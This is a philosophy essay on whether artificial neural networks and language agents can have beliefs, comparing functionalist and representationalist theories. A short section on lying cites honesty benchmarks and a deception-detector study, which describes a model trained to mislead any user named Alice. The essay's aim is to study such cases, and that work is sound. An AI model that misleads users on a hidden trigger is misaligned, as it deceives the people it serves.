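# Functionalist and representationalist accounts of belief, applied to artificial neural networks

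## What is a belief, and what in a neural network could be one?

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. People have beliefs about ordinary things as well as creeds and considered opinions. They believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk, usually without thinking about either. Artificial neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots, now produce true statements on a wide range of subjects. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether anything in these systems amounts to believing those statements. Settling this requires an account of belief and some idea of what happens inside the network.

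### Attitude and content

Most contemporary philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The proposition a person believes is the content of the belief, and it determines how the world has to be for the belief to be true.

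Content alone does not make a state a belief. Suppose one person believes that it is raining, another wants it to rain, and a third supposes that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead. All three states have the same content, but if it is not raining, only the first person is mistaken.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to machines. Suppose an engineer finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so the engineer needs to know the whole proposition. The engineer also needs to know the system's attitude to it, because a system that represents an earthquake may have it as a goal or as part of its model of what has happened. Chalmers grants that "belief" and "desire" have many human connotations, and he allows for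 looser counterparts, such as "model" and "goal", that do not presuppose a mind.

Belief also seems to come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Betting is the usual way to give this number a meaning. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. She should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise.

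The relation between credence and plain belief is unsettled. A woman who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose. Yet many people would naturally say that she regards the matter as open and does not believe that it will lose. She may flatly believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. If that description is right, belief is not simply credence above some threshold.

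The distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs also matters for networks. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this belief dispositional, because she holds it even when she isn't using it. It becomes occurrent when the question comes up and she actively judges that the capital is Paris. Dispositional beliefs need not all be stored individually. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody stores all of those beliefs. A common response is that people believe such things implicitly, because they can quickly derive them from something they do store. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, so even for humans there is no sharp line between what a person believes and what she doesn't.

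### How a language model works

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales whatever passes along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. For each input, the network computes new numbers, called activations.

The dominant design for language models is the transformer, of which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a compact account. Take the input "The capital of France is". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that in real models runs to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a long series of layers, and two things happen in each. A mechanism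 called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can take up information from "capital" and "France". A small ordinary network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model gives "Paris" a high probability here and "banana" almost none. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

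A model's context window is the text available to it at each step, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the model has already written. The weights do not change during a conversation. A new conversation starts from the same weights with an empty context, unless the product feeds saved notes back in as text.

A language model's output probabilities cannot be read directly as credences, because they are assigned to tokens rather than propositions. When completing a sentence about the capital of France, a model might spread its probability over "Paris", "the" (as in "the city of Paris") and "located" because all of them are ordinary ways to go on. That spread would not indicate any doubt about French geography. According to Millière and Buckner's survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Keeling and Street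 call the step from token probabilities to credences a "bridging problem" and consider it intractable.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers give the network passages from a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights slightly each time to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. This yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. In fine-tuning, developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further, first on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. Many recent models go through an additional stage that trains them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

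Some sceptics argue that a system that only predicts the next token cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might likewise come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Millière and Buckner make the same point, and add that fine-tuning optimises networks for things other than prediction. The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument against belief in networks. Researchers still have to examine a given network to find out whether it tracks the truth, and whether it does so in a way that amounts to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that it may not.

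One of two tools that recur in that work is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, without seeing the input text. For example, a probe might recover from the activations for "The keys to the cabinet" that the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, though the network itself may not use it.

In an intervention, researchers edit a network's activations or weights to see how the output changes. If they erase the information about grammatical number and the model then writes "is" where it previously wrote "are", the network was relying on that information. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen vector to the activations.

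Psychologists have nothing comparable for people. On the other hand, an experimenter can measure a person's credences by offering her bets for money. This doesn't work with a language model, which cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein take this contrast as a reason to look inside the network for evidence of beliefs, but they accept that on many theories a believer needs no inner representation of truth.

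### Four places to look for one belief

Suppose a model reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If it believes that Paris is the capital, what does that belief consist in?

The weights are an obvious place to start. Whatever enables the model to give the answer tomorrow, to a different user, must persist between conversations, and the weights are nearly the only candidate. Chalmers accordingly places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights. A pattern in the weights would then correspond to the sleeper's belief about Paris. It is hard to say which pattern, because the model uses the same weights for everything else it can do.

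Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in the activations. On this proposal, an occurrent judgement that Paris is the capital of France would be one or more vectors that the network computes while processing the question and stops using once the answer is complete. Probes can read activations, which is a practical advantage. But the problem of distinguishing attitude from content returns. A network may well compute a vector with the content "Paris is the capital of France" whether it processes that sentence in a quiz, a novel or a list of common errors. Only some of those vectors, if any, could be judgements that the sentence is true.

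A less familiar candidate is a sentence in the context window. The words "Paris is the capital of France" may appear there because a user typed them or because the model wrote them in its chain of reasoning, and they can then influence everything that follows. The content of such a sentence can be read directly, unlike the content of the weights. But the sentence may be a quotation, a joke or an instruction to pretend, and the model may produce output that contradicts it. Its presence in the window is therefore not enough to establish an attitude, such as belief, toward its content. If the sentence is part of a belief, this must be because of what the network does with it.

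The last possibility is that no single state is the belief. On this view, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it has enough of the relevant dispositions, such as answering "Paris" when asked, correcting a user who writes "Lyon", sending a traveller looking for the French parliament to the right city, and drawing the right conclusions about the capitals of Europe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs of this kind to personality traits, because an extravert need not have any one inner state that makes her extraverted. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that we can predict their behaviour well by attributing beliefs to them. It leaves open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

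These candidates are compatible. The weights produce the activations, the context contributes to them, and together they give the system its dispositions. A dispositionalist can accept that there is a pattern in the weights, but will say it matters only because it supports the right behaviour. So the disagreement is over what makes any of this a belief, and the theories fall into two broad families. According to functionalism, a state is a belief because of its functional role, that is, its typical causes, its interactions with other states and its effects on behaviour, whatever the state is made of. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content and to use it in the way beliefs are used. The two families overlap, and several prominent philosophers have held both views.

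### Lying, deceiving and knowing

People now say that a chatbot lied, that it tried to deceive its developers, or that it knows some chemistry. Many such claims assume that AI systems have beliefs. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement does not actually have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, but on the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied. Knowledge also depends on belief, since most philosophers treat knowing that something is so as a kind of believing it.

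*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, accepts that a model without beliefs cannot lie in this sense, so it has to establish a belief first. It asks the model a neutral question three times, adds two questions on related details, and credits the model with a belief only if all the answers agree. This method adopts one of the candidates above, because it measures belief by a small sample of the model's dispositions to answer. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors for language models, warns that such evidence may not be enough to identify a model's beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to identical behaviour.

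Deception in the strong sense also requires aiming to influence what someone believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any plan, with a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. The paper also discusses a model that its developers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. The model misleads Alice, but probably as a trained reflex rather than to make her believe something. To tell a reflex from a bluff, researchers need to know what the system believes about the other party.

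Suppose a prompt states as fact that the capital of France is Lyon, and the model then tells a user "Lyon". If the model's belief is the pattern in its weights, it has asserted something it believes to be false, which is at least part of lying. If the sentence in the context window has become its belief, the answer is sincere. If belief is a matter of dispositions, whether the answer is sincere depends on how the model behaves in the rest of the conversation, such as whether it also directs visitors to the French parliament to Lyon. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so an answer that looks like a lie when compared with what the model says elsewhere may be better described as honest.

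## What do functionalists say a belief is?

Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays, much as biologists count an organ as a heart because it circulates blood, even though hearts differ a good deal between species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for it to stop, and wincing. In humans some kind of neural activity may play this role, while in a Martian a state made of silicon might. Philosophers call this possibility of the same mental state occurring in different materials multiple realizability. If it holds for belief too, being made of numbers and chips does not prevent a network from believing things.

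*Against Coercion* (2026) states that if an AI has internal states functionally identical to human beliefs, it has beliefs. Few functionalists would dispute this. But no existing network matches a human in every causal detail, so functionalists also need to say how much of a belief's causal role a state has to play, and where the description of that role comes from.

### Defining belief and desire together

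Functionalism developed partly in response to the failure of logical behaviourism, which held that a statement about someone's mental state is equivalent to a statement about how she is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. What Gene does depends on his desires as well as his beliefs. A definition of his belief therefore has to mention his desires, and a definition of his desires has to mention his beliefs, which looks circular.

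In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis published a way out, which builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. It begins with platitudes, things that everybody knows about how beliefs and desires work. A full collection would be long, but three clauses are enough to show the method:

- **Evidence:** signs that p, such as a notice in a shop window, tend to cause a person to believe that p.
- **Action:** if a person desires q and believes that doing A would bring q about, this tends to cause her to do A.
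- **Inference:** if a person believes that p and believes that if p then q, this tends to cause her to believe that q.

Joined together, the clauses form a small theory, T(belief, desire). Apart from "belief" and "desire", it contains only words for signs, actions and causes. The next step is to replace the two mental terms with variables, which gives T(x, y). The evidence clause now reads "signs that p tend to put a person in state x with the content p", and the other clauses change in the same way. Finally, a claim of existence goes in front:

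∃x ∃y T(x, y)

The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There are x and y such that T(x, y)." Belief is whatever state fills the place of x, and desire is whatever state fills the place of y. So a system believes that p if and only if there are states x and y such that T(x, y) is true of that system, and the system is in x with the content p. The definition is no longer circular, because it introduces both states at once without using the word "belief" or "desire".

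The definition also requires that only one pair of states satisfy T. If two pairs satisfied T in the same system, T would not determine which pair was the system's beliefs and desires.

### An agent that reads "the shop closes at five"

Suppose a developer builds an agent by connecting a language model to a web browser, a courier service and a text file with two headings, Observations and Goals. Before each step, a program pastes the file into the model's context window, and the model writes either a new line for the file or a command. The agent's owner has entered "Get a cake from the shop today" under Goals. The agent reads "the shop closes at five" on the shop's website and enters that sentence under Observations.

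The evidence clause holds if the website caused the entry, so that the agent would have written "six" if the site had given six. For the inference clause, suppose the file also contains the line "A courier needs forty minutes to reach the shop". The model derives a third line from these two, "A courier has to leave by twenty past four", and adds it to the file. The agent then sends a courier at four, as the action clause requires. If the developer deletes the goal, the agent sends nobody. If she changes "five" to "six" before the model derives the third line, the deadline for leaving moves to twenty past five.

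Having a sentence under Observations is therefore the state that fills the first place in T, and having one under Goals fills the second. According to the toy theory, the agent believes that the shop closes at five.

Functionalists disagree about what the belief is in such a case. Realizer functionalists identify it with the state that plays the role, which is a line of text in the agent and presumably something neural in its owner. On this view, an engineer can look for the belief, and its causal role is straightforward, because the line of text led to the courier's departure. Role functionalists identify the belief with a higher-level property, that of being in some state that plays the role. They can say that the agent and its owner are in the same state when both believe that the shop closes at five. But they have to explain what the higher-level property contributes if the line of text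 already caused the departure, which philosophers call the causal exclusion problem.

The requirement of a unique pair also raises a complication. When the model processes the pasted line, its activations presumably also carry the information that the shop closes at five, and they too affect what the agent does. A functionalist can accommodate both by treating the line in the file as the agent's dispositional belief and the activations as its occurrent one.

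A more serious worry is that T may fit something other than belief. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, many researchers look for beliefs in language models by listing the features of belief and then searching the network for a representation that has them. Friedman and Duede object that such a representation might be a mere acceptance. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom accepting something means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a treasurer who expects a grant to arrive may still budget as though it won't.

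Acceptances guide action and combine with each other much as beliefs do. If the owner of the shopping agent types "Work on the assumption that the shop closes at half past four", the agent may store the line and plan with it in exactly the same way. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay constant across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. They doubt that probes, as researchers now use them, can detect this difference, and recommend observing a system's behaviour while varying the evidence and the stakes.

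A functionalist can accept all of this and add a clause to T saying that what a system believes does not change merely because the stakes are higher. People know this about belief, so it belongs among the platitudes. The reply seems right, but it implies that the three-clause theory is too short, and it leaves open how many clauses the full theory needs.

### Common sense or cognitive science

Common-sense functionalists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls analytic functionalists, build T entirely from platitudes, the things people ordinarily know about the mind. They take these platitudes to fix what the word "belief" means. Some platitudes emerge only under patient questioning, and others enter common sense from science over time.

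Psychofunctionalists instead take T from the best scientific theory of human cognition. Jerry Fodor, an early defender of this approach, gave the example of a psychologist who explains forgetting by positing a process called memory trace decay, which stress and emotion affect in distinctive ways. Any process that does what the theory describes is trace decay, whatever its chemistry. Psychofunctionalists expect to define belief the same way. By relying on a scientific theory, they can separate states that common sense distinguishes poorly, such as depression and sadness, and drop supposed states that have no scientific evidence, such as hysteria.

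These two ways of filling in T can lead to opposite conclusions about the shopping agent. A common-sense functionalist will probably say that it believes the shop closes at five, as long as it also satisfies the platitudes that the toy theory left out. Now suppose that a mature science of human belief includes the generalisations that unused beliefs fade, that emotion affects which beliefs last, and that people automatically believe what they read and can reject it only by a further effort. Some psychologists already defend the last of these. The line in the agent's file does not fade, the agent has no emotions, and its developer could easily have the program check each sentence before storing it. A psychofunctionalist who includes these generalisations in T will conclude that the agent has no beliefs, even though she agrees with the common-sense functionalist about everything that happens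 inside it.

Conversely, a network that answers inconsistently could fail the common-sense test for belief but pass the psychofunctionalist's on this point. Common sense leads us to expect that someone who believes the shop closes at five will say so however we word the question. A network that answers "five" to one wording and "six" to another does not meet that expectation. But some philosophers hold that human beliefs are fragmented, so that people draw on different and even inconsistent beliefs in different situations. If the science of belief ends up supporting them, a psychofunctionalist may regard some inconsistency as normal in a believer.

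Minimal functionalism requires less than either. It has no canonical statement, but the idea is to keep only the conditions a state must meet for anyone to call it a belief. The state must respond to evidence, combine with other such states and guide action. A system with states like this has beliefs in a minimal sense, even if it never forgets anything and feels no surprise when it turns out to be wrong.

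*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) defends a similar position, that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with limited belief-like states. It treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so one can credit a network with something like belief without equating the network with a person. It also distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system is built, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which mostly do not. If belief is shallow, facts about memory decay have little bearing on whether the shopping agent has beliefs.

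The difficulty for minimal functionalists is explaining why these clauses are the essential ones. Someone who thinks a believer must be capable of surprise will want to add a clause, and the Ramsey-Lewis method can't be used to show that she is wrong, because it turns whichever theory of belief one starts with into a definition.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Agents broadly like the one with the shopping list already exist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call them language agents and argue in *AI Wellbeing* that they have beliefs. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a larger program that records observations, plans and goals as sentences and supplies them to the model when the agent has to decide what to do. The paper's wider conclusion is that these agents may have wellbeing, but its argument about belief can be assessed separately.

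Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that covers its occupation, relationships and goals. It records each observation as a sentence of ordinary English in a "memory stream". GPT-3.5, a language model, scores these memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The model then draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the inhabitant can revise as events unfold. One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It visited and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in the plan.

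Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that, for such an agent, believing that P is having a declarative sentence with the content P in its memory stream. They then go through theories of belief, starting with those that require the least internal structure. Dispositionalists and interpretationists look mainly at how a system acts, and the party planner acts like someone who believes certain things and wants the party to succeed. A stored English sentence that shapes what the agent does also appears to be the kind of inner representation that representationalists require. They think Lewis's functionalism leads to the same conclusion "more or less directly", because the designers made the stored sentences work in the way the platitudes describe. Since all these theories support the conclusion, a reader can accept it without choosing between them.

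The step that relies on design needs more support, though. A model can disregard a sentence in its context window and plan around other information, such as the closing times that were most common in its training data. Whether the stored sentence plays the role of a belief depends on how reliably the agent's plans follow it when it conflicts with other information. Developers can test this by editing the sentence and checking whether the plan changes, which is far easier with a text file than with a pattern in the weights.

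Psychofunctionalists can deny on different grounds that language agents have beliefs, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. Language agents differ greatly from humans on the inside, so a theory of human cognition may not fit them. The agent stores sentences as text in a memory stream and retrieves them by having a language model rate their relevance. If a belief must be a state that people acquire, store and lose according to the laws of human psychology, these sentences may not count as beliefs, because they do a similar job by other means. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that some philosophers regard this kind of exclusion as a serious objection to psychofunctionalism itself. But the objection succeeds only if it is wrong to exclude these agents, which a psychofunctionalist will deny.

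Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident that the argument applies to language models on their own, because it isn't clear that the models' desires are stable enough for them to count as agents. Goldstein and Levinstein come to a similar view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. On the Ramsey-Lewis definition, a system has no beliefs if nothing in it fills the place of desire.

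### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, later called "Blockhead", that converses intelligently although almost nothing goes on inside it. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the machine searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for whatever the user has typed and returns the matching response. Block was criticising the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed as a replacement for the question of whether a computer can think. A computer passes if its answers could fool a questioner into taking it for a human being. Blockhead would pass, yet it is hard to credit it with any beliefs.

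Suppose someone tells Blockhead that the shop closes at five, then asks whether a courier who sets off at half past four and needs forty minutes will get there in time. Blockhead answers "No". When she asks what time the shop closes, it answers "Five". A person would give both answers because of a single belief, but Blockhead gives them because of two separate entries in its database. If a technician changed "Five" to "Six", Blockhead would still answer "No" to the question about the courier. No state in Blockhead with the content that the shop closes at five combines with other states to produce new ones, so the inference clause fails.

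A defender of Blockhead might answer that it does have an internal state, since it has to keep a record of the conversation so far, which changes when someone mentions the closing time and affects every later reply. But the record affects later replies only as a whole, and no part of it plays the role of one belief among others. An early version of functionalism, which Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, has the same problem. Putnam identified mental states with the states in a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O". Each of these is a total state of the machine, so the machine is in only one at a time. A person has many beliefs at once, which combine differently on different occasions, and this is hard to describe with a single state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,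 most functionalists adopted Ramsey sentences because the states in a machine table are total.

The lookup table is a good objection to theories that require only the right behaviour, and functionalists can use it to argue for looking beyond behaviour. But it also makes their own theory harder to test. If two systems can give the same answers while only one of them satisfies T, a transcript of a network's answers cannot by itself show that the network has beliefs. Researchers also need to intervene on the network's states to find out whether changing one state changes all the conclusions that depend on it.

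Nobody could build a real Blockhead. If a user could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of twenty turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be conceivable, but it does mean that language models must work in some other way. Millière and Buckner add that these models produce text that does not occur in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

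A weaker form of the worry is more realistic. Millière and Buckner also report that the success of language models is often brittle, and that a superficial change in how a task is presented can make performance collapse. A network may therefore resemble a lookup table in some areas and not in others. It might answer a question about the capital of France from one memorised phrase and a question about the seat of the French government from another, with no common state behind the two answers. It could still reason properly about closing times. On a functionalist view, then, a network that has beliefs about one subject may have none about another.

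### Letting in too much, or too little

A thermostat has a state that varies with room temperature and, together with a setting, switches the heating on. It roughly satisfies the evidence and action clauses, but not the inference clause, because it has only one reading and nothing to combine it with. A minimal functionalist who left out the inference clause would struggle to explain why thermostats don't have beliefs.

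But some very simple devices pass even with the clause in place. A heating controller might combine the information that a window is open with the information that it is freezing outside, and shut down the boiler. Functionalists can add more clauses to T, or they can accept that the controller has a state that is slightly like a belief. The second response is less strange if belief comes in degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place artificial systems on a spectrum, with simple sensors near microbes, language agents near adult humans, and self-driving cars considerably further from humans than language agents. They also mention a reply from interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, who hold that a system counts as a believer only if attributing beliefs explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. On this view a thermostat has no beliefs, because its mechanism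 is enough to explain what it does.

Block used the economy of Bolivia as an example of a system to which a functionalist theory might wrongly attribute mental states. An economy has many states that affect one another, and if T contains few enough claims, it might happen to be true of some of them. The usual reply is that common sense contains more than the first few platitudes that come to mind, so a system would be much less likely to satisfy the full T by accident.

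The choice of inputs and outputs also affects which systems T includes. If the inputs are light on the retina and the outputs are movements of the limbs, T excludes the economy of Bolivia, but also every network that deals only in text. If T refers only to "input" and "output", imports and exports may qualify. The toy theory's phrase "signs that p" falls between these descriptions, but a functionalist who uses it has to explain why a rise in imports is not a sign that p for the economy. That requires an account of what gives a state the content p, and T presupposes contents.

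Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a harder case, in which a novelist invents characters with detailed beliefs and desires and works out what such people would do at each stage. Her reasoning is a kind of simulation, and states inside a simulation can play functional roles, so her characters seem to qualify as believers. To avoid this result, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system lacks real beliefs if the explanation of everything it does depends on someone else's thoughts about its doing it. They use this condition to rule out the characters and marionettes, and also apply it to companies like Microsoft, which can sue a rival only because a lawyer decides to file the papers on its behalf.

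The same condition would exclude a Blockhead whose programmers had thought up each reply in advance. It may also exclude the inhabitants of Smallville, whose behaviour comes from a language model that works out what a character with a given backstory would do, much as the novelist does. If that model itself has thoughts about the character's behaviour, the character is a kind of marionette.

Psychofunctionalists face the opposite charge. Block called their view "chauvinistic" because it denies that creatures whose inner workings only roughly resemble ours can share our mental states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know the aliens had beliefs and desires even while we were unsure whether their cognitive machinery could produce consciousness. The same seems true of memory, since almost everyone would say the aliens believed the Earth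 was inhabited without first studying how they forget things.

A psychofunctionalist can reply that such judgements are provisional. People once had good reasons for calling whales fish, and biologists corrected them. On this view, aliens and networks may have states that do much of what beliefs do but belong to a different kind, for which we have no word yet. Many psychofunctionalists accept this and think that only creatures psychologically similar to us should count as having our mental states.

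This position is consistent, but it makes the dispute over the shopping agent look partly verbal, because the psychofunctionalist and the common-sense functionalist can agree on every causal fact about the text file and still disagree about whether to call the stored line a belief. The more useful description depends on what we want to explain. We can predict when the courier will leave just from knowing that the agent has a stored line about closing time and a goal that makes it relevant. But the laws of human forgetting would not help much in predicting what the agent will remember next month.

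## What do representationalists say a belief is?

Jerry Fodor, the psychofunctionalist with the example of memory trace decay, was also the best-known representationalist. In his view, a person believes that p when she stands in a certain relation to an inner representation that means that p. With S for the believer, r for the representation and B for the relation, the formula is:

S believes that p if and only if ∃r (r means that p, and S bears B to r)

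The other attitudes have the same form with a different relation in place of B. Someone who wants the shop to close at five also has a representation with that meaning, but she stands in the desire relation to it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that this explains why people can believe, doubt and hope for the same things. The formula leaves open what gives r its meaning, which is the subject of psychosemantics, the theory of content.

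### What the belief box stands for

Philosophers often say, metaphorically, that a believer has a representation in her "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains the phrase as a blanket term for B, whatever computational role the representations behind our beliefs turn out to have.

The shopping agent has something close to a real belief box, because its text file has one heading for observations and another for goals. The sentence "The shop closes at five" means the same under either heading. Under Observations, it leads the agent to send a courier by twenty past four. Under Goals, it might lead the agent to write to ask the shop to close on time. But the heading matters only because of what the program does with it. If the developer rewrote the program so that the agent tried to make the sentences under Observations true, that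 part of the file would become its desire box.

So representationalists need to say what role makes a relation to a representation count as belief rather than some other relation, and they borrow from functionalists to do so. The representation must be available for inferences to which it is relevant, and the believer must be able to use it to work out how to get what she wants. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the details of this role from cognitive science, as psychofunctionalists do, but a representationalist could also take them from common-sense platitudes.

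Functionalists and representationalists therefore agree that a belief's role matters, but disagree about whether a distinct inner representation has to play it. A second agent might always send its couriers in time for a five o'clock closing and adjust correctly when the hours change, although no part of it represents that the shop closes at five. A functionalist can say that this agent believes the shop closes at five if its states together do everything her theory requires, but a representationalist can't, however well the agent performs.

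### Sentences or maps

Fodor also held that the representations resemble sentences, a view called the language of thought hypothesis. They have parts that recur in other representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. The thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers, which is why both are about the same animals. The language is more like the code inside a computer than like English or any other language that people speak. A programmer could translate that code into English, but the computer's user never sees it.

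Others think beliefs are more like maps. In 1929 Frank Ramsey described the most basic kind of belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". Lewis, who used Ramsey's technique to define belief, also came to favour a map-like view, and more recently Elisabeth Camp, Michael Rescorla and others have worked out how such representations might function. An important advantage maps share with sentences is that their parts can be rearranged, so anyone who can represent the river as north of the mountain can also represent the mountain as north of the river.

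The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which maps seem to work better than sentences. Someone who learns that a mountain is 20 kilometres north of a river, not 15 as she had thought, can move the mountain on her map. The map then immediately shows a new distance from the mountain to the coast and a new direction from the mountain to the oasis. If she instead stores a list of sentences and corrects the one about the river, the others stay the same until she works out the consequences. People often seem to update related beliefs without effort, which favours maps.

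But people also fail to update, and a single map can't easily represent their mistakes. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be drawn on one map. A map theorist can say that Lewis had several maps and used them on different occasions, but must then explain how a mind keeps them separate and chooses between them. Maps also represent vague information poorly. The sentence "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify how many lakes there are or where they lie, but a cartographer has to draw a particular number of lakes in particular places.

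Fodor's formula doesn't settle this dispute, since r could be a sentence, a map or something else, and a mind might use several formats. Some philosophers doubt that the difference between maps and sentences is important, but it affects what to look for in a network. A language-of-thought theorist expects separate parts for the shop, the closing and the hour, combined according to rules. A map theorist may accept a structure in which positions stand for times and moving the shop's closing time changes how long the courier has left.

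### How one thought leads to another

The main argument for inner representations starts from ordinary reasoning. The agent's owner believes that couriers are late when it rains. She sees rain and concludes that her courier will be late. Her conclusion makes sense because of what her earlier thoughts mean. But her reasoning is also a process in her brain, and nerve cells respond to chemicals and electrical signals, not to meanings. How can a physical process lead from one thought to another in a way that fits what the thoughts mean?

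Fodor answered that thinking is computation. Suppose someone types 4 into cell A1 of a spreadsheet in which column B doubles column A. The computer stores a code for 4, and a rule that responds only to the form of that code produces the code for 8 in B1. The computer can get the right answer without understanding numbers because engineers matched its rules for handling codes to the rules of arithmetic. If thoughts are representations with a form as well as a meaning, the owner's brain could do the same with thoughts about rain and couriers. A rule that takes any thoughts of the form P and "if P then Q" and produces Q will lead from true thoughts to true thoughts, whatever P and Q mean.

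Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment suggesting that people do follow such rules, even unconsciously. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for the participants to notice, and this made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. We would expect this pattern if the participants were making an inference, since the sentence doesn't imply that there is a 3 if there is an 8. The result isn't conclusive, because associations can also run in one direction. For example, people who can easily recite the alphabet forwards often struggle to recite it backwards.

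Critics of Fodor's answer object that it seems to give meaning no causal role. The form of the code makes the spreadsheet display 8, and it would do so even if the codes stood for apples or nothing at all. A representationalist can accept this about each step but reply that meaning explains why the system has these rules. The engineers chose the doubling rule because the codes stand for numbers, and evolution or learning might have shaped the brain's rules in a similar way.

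### The case against dispositionalism

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists, who identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and reason, can't explain what beliefs do. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile. Something has to hit it, and what happens next depends on its structure. Similarly, someone disposed to take an umbrella doesn't take one until something happens in her mind.

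A dispositionalist might answer that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this underlying thing is neural, nobody has found a kind of brain state that goes with a particular belief, and the belief would amount to an enormous list of unrelated states. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations, which the dispositionalist was trying to do without. The two philosophers accept that dispositions can be useful for prediction. Knowing that a man is conscientious helps us guess that he has no credit card debt, but his conscientiousness isn't an item in his mind that interacts with what he sees to produce his next action.

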